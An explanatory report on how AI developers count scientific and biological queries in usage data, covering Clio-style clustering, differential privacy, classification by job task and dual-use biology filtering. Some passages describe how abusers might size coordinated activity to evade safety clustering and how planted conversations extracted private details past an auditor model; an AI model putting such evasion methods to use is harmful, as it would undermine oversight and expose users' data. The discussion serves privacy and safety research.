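# What AI Developers' Usage Data Shows About Scientific and Biological Queries

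## What usage data is and what people want to learn from it

Usage data, or telemetry, is the record that an AI developer keeps of how people use its products. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, this record consists mainly of what the user typed, any files they attached, and what the model answered. It also includes details such as the account, the time, the language and the model that replied. A coding agent, which is a model that edits a user's files and runs commands with some independence, produces a longer record because one instruction can set off dozens of steps. Customers can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), so some requests may come from software without a person typing them. Developers run classifiers, which are models that sort text by topic or flag it for safety reasons, on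 much of this traffic and add the results to the record.

Almost nobody outside an AI developer can see its usage data. The conversations are stored on the developer's servers and can contain medical details, unpublished results and trade secrets. When Anthropic announced a pilot programme for outside researchers in 2026, it said that outsiders otherwise have two options. They can read the analyses that developers publish, which reflect real use but often answer the developer's questions, or they can study public collections of conversations such as WildChat, which lean towards casual use. The pilot let three research groups use Claude's usage data to study their own questions, but they received only descriptions of categories and counts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the raw conversations never left the company's servers.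 Anthropic shared most of the categories that described rule-breaking, but altered or removed those that described how users got round its safeguards. These changes affected under 5% of conversations in each study.

Published counts of this kind are recent. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Clio* introduced a system in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that analysts see only the groups. In September 2025, OpenAI released a large study of consumer ChatGPT use, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, and Anthropic published its first study of how businesses use its API. These studies mostly concerned work and the economy. Three studies of scientific use followed a year later, within about ten weeks of each other. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) came out in September, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) followed on 5 November.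 OpenAI announced *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) on 16 November.

### Four counts of one week

Google's study draws on 15 million interactions, Anthropic's on about 207,000 sessions and OpenAI's on more than half a million messages. These units differ, so the counts don't show which study is largest.

A message is one turn by the user. A conversation is a whole exchange, which can contain any number of messages and last for days. A session is one sitting with a chat or coding tool. A user is in practice an account, which only roughly corresponds to a person, since one person can have two accounts and a laboratory can share one.

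In this invented example, a researcher who studies gut bacteria opens a chat on Monday about how bacteria break down fibre and sends 12 messages. On Tuesday, in one sitting, she starts three separate chats: one message to polish an email, two about a recipe, and one asking what a bacterial gene does. On Wednesday she returns to Monday's chat and sends 8 more messages. On Thursday she spends the afternoon with a coding agent that analyses her sequencing data, and types 6 instructions. The table shows her week counted in each unit, with a session classed as biology if most of its messages concern biology.

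| Unit | Total for the week | About biology | Share about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Sessions | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Users | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four percentages are correct. Long technical exchanges raise the message share, while quick errands lower the conversation share because an email polished in one message counts as much as a 20-message discussion. Readers need to know the unit to interpret a claim that some percentage of "use" is biology.

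In a January report on science and mathematics, OpenAI (2026) said that by the end of 2025 ChatGPT was receiving nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in those fields, from nearly 1.3 million users. That is an average of between six and seven messages per user each week. The number of messages had grown by about 47% over the year, but that growth could have come from new users, from existing users asking more, or from both. The number of users is the better measure of how many people rely on the model.

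Even "user" needs a definition. In its charts of adoption over time, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) treats people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the month began. A researcher who sent no messages that week would not be counted for that month.

Dividing one published count by another can also mislead. An Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, or 1.7 sessions per person. But it also reports average use of 20 hours a week. The two figures are consistent only if the sessions are a sample, in which case the 1.7 reflects how sessions were sampled and doesn't measure how often people use Claude Code.

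People can also change the unit of measurement when they repeat a result. OpenAI described its 2025 study as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. The summary *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports the study's results in messages, about 73% of which were probably unrelated to work by July 2025. Someone combining the two could easily write that 73% of conversations were unrelated to work, which is a different claim.

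### Whose traffic the developer can count

Consumer traffic comes from free accounts and individual subscriptions, and most published research uses it. The 2025 ChatGPT study covered only consumer plans. Anthropic's study of scientists also used consumer sessions, from 2 August to 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A professor who pays for her own subscription can appear in such a study. If her university buys access for its staff instead, her work counts as enterprise traffic, which comes from people who use a chat or coding product under their employer's contract. Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers from the pilot for outside researchers.

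The units in the previous section are harder to apply to API traffic. Suppose the gut-bacteria laboratory writes a script that sends 2,000 abstracts to a model overnight, each in a separate request. No one had a conversation with the model, but in a count of requests the script would far outweigh the researcher's own 30 messages. Google's study includes some API use along with its consumer products. API records are also short-lived. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions such as enforcement of its usage rules. Customers may also reach a model through a cloud company. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on the version that Google manages, Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider, not Anthropic, as the processor of the data.

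Some organisations negotiate zero retention, which means Anthropic stores neither the prompt nor the answer after returning the answer, so later studies cannot include them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, according to its guidance for these customers. These results record that a classifier flagged something, but not the text needed to check whether the flag was right.

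From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only when many requests are analysed together. Financial, healthcare and legal firms found those terms hard to accept. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September Anthropic had announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose the month before. Drug companies have much the same reasons as hospitals to keep their questions private, so some of the most serious life-science use may leave no data for researchers to count.

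### Dual use in biology

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect people or to hurt them. Vaccine researchers study how a virus causes disease so that they can prevent it, and toxicologists work out how much of a substance is poisonous so that regulators can set a safe limit. Someone who wanted to do harm would be interested in some of the same facts. Anthropic's help pages for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, give virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples of dual-use biology. These are broad fields in which many thousands of people work.

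A misuse-adjacent request is one whose subject overlaps with knowledge that could help someone cause biological harm, whatever the asker's purpose. The definition leaves out purpose because the text of a request is seldom enough to determine it. A student revising for an exam and a person with bad intentions can type the same sentence. A count of misuse-adjacent requests therefore measures how often people ask about these subjects, and most of those people may be doing their jobs. Dangerous use could also exceed the count, since a harmful project would involve many requests that look ordinary individually.

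The number of requests a developer blocks also depends on where the developer sets its filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A chart of blocked requests would show a steep fall that month even if users had kept asking the same things.

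### What the data is supposed to settle

People want to learn two things from these records. The first is how much legitimate life-science work depends on the models, meaning how many researchers use them and for which parts of the job. The second is how often people seek dangerous help. Safety was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for building Clio, since people use language models in too many ways for pre-release tests to cover.

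Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, reported on a collection of misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. Cases like these show that dangerous use occurs, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many cases went unnoticed and how many requests the investigators searched.

Both questions meet in a practical decision, which is how strictly to restrict a model's answers about biology. Suppose a developer considers a tighter filter that would block *L* more legitimate requests a month and *D* more dangerous ones. Let *c* be the average cost of blocking a legitimate request, and *h* the average harm expected from answering a dangerous one. Tightening the filter is worth it if

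*D* × *h* > *L* × *c*.

Usage data can help estimate *L*, the number of legitimate requests, and, in principle, *D*, the number of dangerous ones. It provides little evidence about *h*, the harm from answering a dangerous request, which depends on what a person could do with the answer, and only weak evidence about *c*, the harm from refusing a legitimate one. Yet *h* may be enormous. If it were a million times *c*, stopping one dangerous request would justify refusing up to a million legitimate ones, and the decision would depend on whether *D* is zero, one or fifty. A count can be accurate enough to describe biologists' everyday use and still be useless for distinguishing between those three values.

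Anthropic's reasoning about Fable 5 was much the same, though without the algebra. When it released the model, the company expected its biology classifiers to catch many legitimate users. It later wrote that it accepted this because misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic. These users' requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused, so *c* was the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference can be small for a student's question and large for a drug-discovery team's, so it matters what life scientists ask for as well as how many of them there are.

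A developer can also try to lower *L* by checking who the user is, rather than loosening the filter for everyone. When Anthropic announced free and discounted subscriptions for scientists, it limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models for the time being, but said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to its most capable models. The programme had enrolled its first participants. How large such a programme has to be depends on how many people now use these models for serious biology.

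## Turning private conversations into published counts

Developers count conversations that people aren't supposed to read by having a model read them. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, though the research papers about it use the older name. The gut-bacteria researcher's Monday chat, in which she asked how bacteria break down fibre, can show how the system works. Suppose she also named her university and a colleague somewhere in the chat's 20 messages.

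### One conversation's route through Clio

Clio starts with a random sample, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. For its general picture of Claude use, Anthropic sampled whole conversations, so long and short ones were equally likely to be chosen. For its comparison of languages, it sampled the model's answers and then kept one per conversation. This makes the 20-message fibre chat about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a one-message request, although Anthropic still reports the results as percentages of "conversations".

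A model then reads the chat and answers a set of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets, such as what language the conversation is in and what the user asked for. Ordinary code handles simple facets such as the number of turns. Anthropic used a small, cheap model because this step processes every conversation in the sample. It estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, including $45 for this step. Anthropic instructs the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For the fibre chat, the answer might be that the user wanted an explanation of how gut bacteria digest dietary fibre. That summary should omit the university and the colleague, and it also leaves out most of the science. Clio groups the chat using this summary rather than the 20 messages.

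To compare summaries, Clio uses a separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list had two numbers, we could plot the summaries as points on a map, where the fibre question would be close to a question about probiotics and far from a cake recipe. Clio's lists have 768 numbers, which is too many to plot, but a computer can calculate the distance between any two points.

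Clio then groups nearby points with an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its group, the algorithm is trying to make this total small:

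Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²

Every conversation goes into exactly one group, or cluster, even if it fits none of them well. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, since conversations vary continuously and a larger *k* divides them into smaller clusters. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the sample size, sometimes setting it in the many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret because people who abuse Claude could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

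A larger model names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. The fibre chat might belong to a cluster called "Explain gut microbiology and digestion".

Thousands of cluster names are too many to read, so Clio groups the clusters into a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match what they now contain. Clio repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of categories. Anthropic's examples include a broad category for explaining scientific concepts and doing academic research, and a much narrower one for cancer immunology.

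This process assigns each cluster to a category as a whole. Suppose one cluster contains requests to analyse sequencing data, like the researcher's Thursday session with a coding agent. If the model files that cluster under programming, none of its conversations count towards the biology total. A published share for biology can therefore depend on a few decisions about borderline clusters.

### Four layers of privacy protection

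Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the model that summarizes conversations has instructions to leave out private details. Second, Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Third, the model that names the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details. Finally, an auditor model reads the names and descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private details. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to cover facts that point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15. By that definition, a small laboratory's unpublished project is private even if no one's name appears.

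Anthropic's 2024 paper doesn't give the thresholds. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says only that they require a "meaningful diversity" of users and inputs. It also mentions a separate version of Clio for safety work, and staff can link that version's results to accounts. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. It also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will remove more small clusters.

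To test the four layers, Anthropic had the auditor rate material from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the finished cluster descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a test of 1,237 examples, but Anthropic made the private examples in that test by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore provides less evidence of how well the auditor detects cases where several ordinary details together identify someone.

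### How often conversations land in the right group

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages. Its staff chose 20 broad subjects, and Claude generated narrower topics within each and wrote the chats. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the subjects, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing.

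This is good evidence that Clio can sort chats into a known list of broad subjects, but weaker evidence about the categories Clio generates itself. When Anthropic had Clio build the whole hierarchy, most of the results were sensible, but many chats about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered fixing technology problems. The synthetic chats may also have been easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each of them to fit one topic.

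Accuracy fell from 94% to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful or unethical subjects, the kind of material that matters most for questions about misuse. Anthropic attributed the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test chats worse.

Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats that covered several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but each conversation counts towards only one cluster. If the researcher had ended her fibre chat by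 asking for help with a grant budget, one of the two subjects would probably have gone uncounted.

### Starting from fixed categories

Clio groups the conversations first and names the groups afterwards, whereas OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used categories that its researchers had chosen in advance. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a tool first removes personal details from the ChatGPT messages. Five classifiers then assign labels from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 entries, and OpenAI publishes only results aggregated across 100 users.

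Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), researchers at Microsoft, used a similar method with a higher minimum. They studied about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. A model sorted each conversation into one of nine purposes and one of 30 subject areas. Earlier research had compared labels from a model given closely related instructions with the consensus of human readers. Agreement was 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two human readers also judged whether users had completed their tasks, but they agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. Subjects therefore seem easier to label than outcomes, which is some reassurance for counts of biology conversations.

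Fixed categories stay the same from month to month, so analysts can follow a trend and test the labels against human judgement. But analysts can only count what someone thought to list. A list with one label for biology can't show whether people are asking about gut bacteria or crop disease. Clio can find subjects that nobody expected, but two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a difference in size between two clusters may be due to chance. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for describing what each category contains. Clio can do both, because a facet can be a multiple-choice question.

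Fixed categories also make it easier to work out a number that the developer withheld. In Anthropic's example, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. If the only other category is high frustration, readers can infer that it contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

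### What a mathematical guarantee would cost

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on tests of how well they do so. None of the four layers sets a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about one person. Anthropic considered formal guarantees difficult to apply because Clio produces detailed written descriptions. Nobody can calculate how much a model's description of a cluster might change if one conversation were removed.

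Differential privacy is a guarantee of exactly this kind. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them includes the researcher's fibre chat. A method *M* that turns datasets into published results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result. The change is at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so someone who sees the results learns little about whether a particular conversation was in the data. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee is weak. Methods usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

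*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type built at Google. Like Clio, it summarises and embeds each conversation, but it finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. Since this model isn't given any conversations or summaries, it has no private details to repeat, and the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on its behaviour.

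Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in the Clio-style summaries that also appeared in Urania's.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | 0.907 | not given |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 | about 3,700 |
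| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 | about 3,300 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 | not given |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 | about 300 |

The strongest privacy setting removed more than nine-tenths of the topics. Moving from very low to low privacy cut the number of clusters by only 11% but cut coverage by 36%, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that the noisy clustering was systematically excluding certain types of conversation. They couldn't tell which types, and anyone using such a system to count conversations about biology would need to know whether those were being excluded.

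The descriptions that remained were also vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style system put the conversation under Russian language support. Urania put it under AI-powered applications and open-source technology, probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. A list of 200 keywords for everything people ask a chatbot might include "biology" but would be unlikely to include "gut bacteria". A model judge chose Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but a model that scored the two systems separately gave both an average below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspected that human readers would be more bothered by the lost detail.

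Part of this loss would shrink with more data. The noise in a count doesn't grow with the dataset, so an error of seven hardly affects a count of 10,000 but can overwhelm a count of ten. Common subjects would gain the most from a larger sample. The guarantee also protects only single conversations rather than people. The researcher had five conversations in her week, so the effective ε for all five together is five times as large.

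Google has nevertheless used the approach. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) builds on Urania to analyze real users' image requests. Other researchers have proposed a new alternative in *SHIP* (2026) and compared it with Urania and other existing methods that offer the same type of guarantee.

### Evidence that information leaks

How much Clio's lack of a guarantee matters depends on who is trying to extract information. In a simple test, Liu and colleagues put one sensitive health conversation among 99 others in half of their runs, then tried to tell from each run's summaries whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania. Neither result is alarming, but they only observed the output and did not try to influence it.

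Annamalai and colleagues tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations in the system to make it expose someone else's. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical chats. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries. With Claude models running the system, the attacker got 39 of 100 diseases right, compared with 22 for a model that guessed without seeing the summaries. With another family of models running it, the attacker got 81 right.

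Larger samples made the attack much harder. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models running the system, the attacker could confidently extract the disease of only 2 patients in 100, even with five known symptoms instead of one. Both answers were correct. The auditor flagged none of the 163 revealing clusters that Annamalai and colleagues gave it across four families of models, and it gave more than half of the clusters the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons for these scores included the absence of names and places. Urania resisted the attack better. With Claude models and an ε of 25, which is very weak protection, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, down from 100%.

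Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but thinks it would take far more effort than the reward justifies. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic, then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance. Both points are reasonable. The experiment shows that the auditor can miss serious leaks, but it didn't involve Anthropic's live system and doesn't show that anyone's data has leaked. The risk seems small for most people whose chats enter a large sample.

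Unlike published counts, redacted logs keep each person's messages together. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people openly described themselves, for example by age or religion, and had a model infer the users' characteristics from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the accuracy of the guesses with the share of each group correctly identified, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

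Deleting names and personal statements doesn't make a long history anonymous, which is a good reason to publish counts and keep the logs private. The model's mistakes also followed stereotypes. It treated technical content as a sign that the user was a man, misidentified half of the women as men, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Similar mistakes could distort a model's estimates of what kinds of people ask about biology. It might well count a female biologist who writes a lot of code as a man.

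### How the wording of a question changes the count

Even if no private information leaks, a poorly worded question to the model can make the counts wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its system is sensitive to how researchers phrase these questions, called facets, and that poor wording can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them.

One cause is a question that the model must answer even when it doesn't apply. Anthropic gives the example of a facet for each user's attitude to running. If someone wants book recommendations, the model might infer that they dislike running because reading is done sitting down. The same could happen with the facet "What biosafety concern does this conversation raise?" The model would probably find some concern in the fibre chat, perhaps that the user was asking about bacteria. The results could then show many conversations with biosafety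 concerns, almost all of them harmless. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

Clio also tends to make conversations sound worse than they are. Its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff find real problems but also draws in innocent conversations. Claude also names issues even when they are minor, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging can become "overconfidence". Clusters are often named for their most worrying conversations, so a reader who sees an alarming name beside a large number may assume that every conversation in the cluster is alarming. Anthropic strongly advises against using such clusters to measure how common a harm is. It also warns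 that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to facets about topics, and shouldn't be cited for facets that judge behaviour or emotions.

These errors are hard to catch because analysts see only the categories and the counts. Normally, a researcher who doubted a category would read 50 of the conversations in it. Clio is designed to avoid this, and only a small number of Anthropic's employees may read conversations, for limited purposes. Anthropic's researchers compensate by revising their questions many times over several weeks.

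The outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot couldn't do that, since every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. WildChat doesn't represent ordinary use well. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains unusually many expert users and many near-identical requests that look automated. In one case Anthropic withheld all the results of a facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. A question that sorted conversations wrongly but gave plausible descriptions would be much harder to notice.

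## Measuring how much use is in the life sciences

Published figures for scientific use range from about 7% of Claude conversations to about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. Much of that gap arises because the two companies count different things as science, and neither figure covers biology alone.

### One request under five schemes

Suppose the gut-bacteria researcher has a script that compares which genes her bacteria switch on when she feeds them two kinds of fibre. The script crashes, so she pastes it into a chatbot with the error message and asks for a fix. The table shows how five schemes would probably label that request.

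| What the scheme classifies | Probable label |
|---|---|
| The job task that the request resembles | Correcting errors in software |
| Its subject | Genetics or microbiology |
| Its purpose | Work, or coursework if she were a student |
| What the model produced | Code |
| The expertise needed to answer it | Advanced science, if the problem takes graduate-level knowledge |

All five labels are reasonable, but only the subject label identifies the request as biology. Classifying requests by job task will tend to undercount biology, because so much of the field now involves writing code. Classifying them by subject can overcount research, because a 14-year-old's homework on cell division and a virologist's grant proposal both count as biology.

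### How Anthropic matches conversations to jobs

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies use mainly by job task. Its method comes from a 2025 paper by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* analysed a million conversations from free and Pro accounts during one week of December 2024. It used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which contains nearly 20,000 short task descriptions.

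A small Claude model first judged whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task. This filter was loose. About 23% of the conversations that passed had nothing to do with work, and another check put coursework at 5–10%. Handa and colleagues kept these because most still resembled some job, as planning your own diet resembles a dietitian's work.

Claude then matched each conversation to one O*NET task. The full list of 19,530 tasks was too long to fit in a single prompt, so Claude had already arranged it into a tree with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude chose the best broad category, then the best narrower category within it, then the best task within that, so it could not correct a wrong first choice at a later step.

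Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these matches by hand. They judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of individual tasks. Because they checked only 150 examples, the true figure for individual tasks could plausibly be from about 80% to 91%. The examples covered all kinds of work and came from users who had submitted feedback, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on biology.

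Finally, the method converts tasks into occupations. O*NET often lists the same task for several occupations, in which case each occupation gets an equal part of the conversations. If *n*ₜ is the number of conversations matched to task *t*, and *m*ₜ is the number of occupations that share it, the count for an occupation is

Σₜ *n*ₜ / *m*ₜ,

added up over all of that occupation's tasks. Suppose 900 conversations match a task about writing up research results, and O*NET lists that task for biologists, physicists and historians. Each occupation gets 300, even if biologists had all 900 conversations. If O*NET also listed the task for university teachers, each occupation would get 225, and a quarter of the conversations would count as education instead of science.

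The occupations fall into 22 major groups. Biologists are in "life, physical, and social science", along with physicists, chemists, economists and psychologists. Many people who work with biology are in other groups. Biology professors are in education, pharmacists are in healthcare and biomedical engineers are in engineering. Handa and colleagues give bioinformatics technicians, who process biological data, as an example of the software roles with the highest AI use.

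The science group's share could be higher or lower than the true share for biology, because the group includes economics and leaves out the researcher's broken script, which arguably counts as biology. The share also doesn't measure how many scientists use Claude, since a conversation that resembles a biologist's work may come from a student or a curious retiree.

Handa and colleagues tested some of their choices and got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation, and when they counted accounts instead of conversations. Those tests support the broad ranking of occupations, in which computing is far ahead of everything else. They don't show whether conversations were divided correctly between computing and biology.

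### The science share over time

The table shows the science group's share in each report. The percentages come from Anthropic's September 2025 report, which compares its first three samples of usage on Claude.ai, the consumer product, and includes API data for the first time.

| Report | Period of the data | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 | 6.3% | not covered |
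| March 2025 | February–March 2025 | 6.8% | not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 7.4% | about 7% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | lower than in August | lower than in August |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | no figure in the main text | no figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | spring 2026 | no figure in the main text | no figure in the main text |

The share on Claude.ai rose by 1.1 percentage points between the first report and the third. This rise is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for a share of 7% in a random sample of a million conversations is about 0.05 points.

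Other kinds of error are larger. Anthropic's chart gives 7.4% for August 2025, but the accompanying text says 7.2%, a difference equal to a third of the apparent rise since March. Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model for classifying conversations between the second and third reports. When it reclassified the August data with the older model, the share of conversations in which users handed over whole tasks fell from 49% to 45%. That check covered how people worked with Claude, not what they worked on, but it shows that a new classifier can move a result by several percentage points without any change in behaviour.

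The rise had at least partly reversed by November. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the science group's share had dropped on both Claude.ai and the API. Education had meanwhile grown to 15% of Claude.ai conversations, from 9% in the first report. Some of that growth may reflect conversations being classified as education instead of science, because an explanation of how cells divide could match a teacher's task or a biologist's. Scientific use may also have declined, and the shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

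A share can also fall because other kinds of use grow. Suppose 74 of every 1,000 conversations concern science, and an advertising campaign attracts new users who add 200 conversations about sport. The science share drops from 7.4% to 6.2%, although the number of science conversations hasn't changed. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar shift in March. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations since November, as more casual users signed up, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because of winter holidays. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points elsewhere, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Students' biology questions probably follow the same calendar, so a comparison between November and February would partly reflect the school year.

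Business Data Solutions also points out that the March report uses O*NET's 2019 occupational codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 version. The 2010 codes put bioinformatics technicians under office and administrative support, and the 2019 codes put them under computer and mathematical occupations. The same conversation about processing gene data could therefore fall into different groups in different reports, and neither group counts as science.

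Coding agents also make the API column harder to interpret. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large part of the API sample. It divides coding work into smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. The 6 instructions the researcher gave a coding agent on Thursday could appear in the API data as dozens of records, nearly all labelled as software. As more scientists use agents, the science group's share of API traffic could fall even though scientists are doing more science with agents.

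The June report changed the method again. Anthropic began sampling continuously instead of taking one week at a time. It also began sorting what Claude produced in each conversation into more than 30 types of output, such as explanations, documents and academic papers. The group's share still cannot be compared with the 2025 figures, and no newer report has extended the series. Anthropic last updated the Index's dashboard on 26 June 2026.

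The August 2025 sample of Claude.ai conversations left out those that Anthropic had flagged as potential safety violations. This could affect biology more than most subjects. If Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged ordinary virology more often than ordinary accounting, the sample would understate the share of conversations about virology.

### Separating biology from the other sciences

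Anthropic also publishes counts for individual tasks, which makes a narrower estimate possible. The March 2025 release of its public data collection, *EconomicIndex* (2025), includes a file of tasks and a table of occupational codes. The US codes put life scientists in a separate subgroup from physical and social scientists. An analyst could find every task that belongs to a life-science occupation, divide shared tasks between occupations, and add up the shares. Technicians would need sorting by hand, because biological, chemical and other technicians share one subgroup.

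The result would probably be too low, partly because the Index protects privacy by leaving out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. Fifteen conversations are only 0.0015% of a sample of a million, but specialised fields have many rarely used tasks, so the omissions could add up. If 500 laboratory tasks had 14 conversations each, the Index would omit 7,000 conversations, or 0.7% of the sample, which is a tenth of the whole science group's share.

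Tasks shared between occupations cause both overcounts and undercounts of life-science use. Handa and colleagues note that O*NET describes many tasks so generally that they fit several occupations. Biologists, chemists and economists all prepare reports and analyse data, and dividing those conversations equally among them would give the right shares only by chance. The count would still miss the researcher's script, because that task is classified under programmers.

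The Index also includes clusters of users' requests. Gene-expression analysis could form its own cluster, but the September 2025 report published only clusters with at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, that excludes any cluster below 0.05% of use. A small research field could have thousands of regular users on Claude and still not appear.

A more direct measurement would use a multiple-choice question about each conversation's subject, with biology as an option. If the question allowed two answers, the broken script could count as both biology and programming. A second question, about the level of the request, would be needed to separate homework from research.

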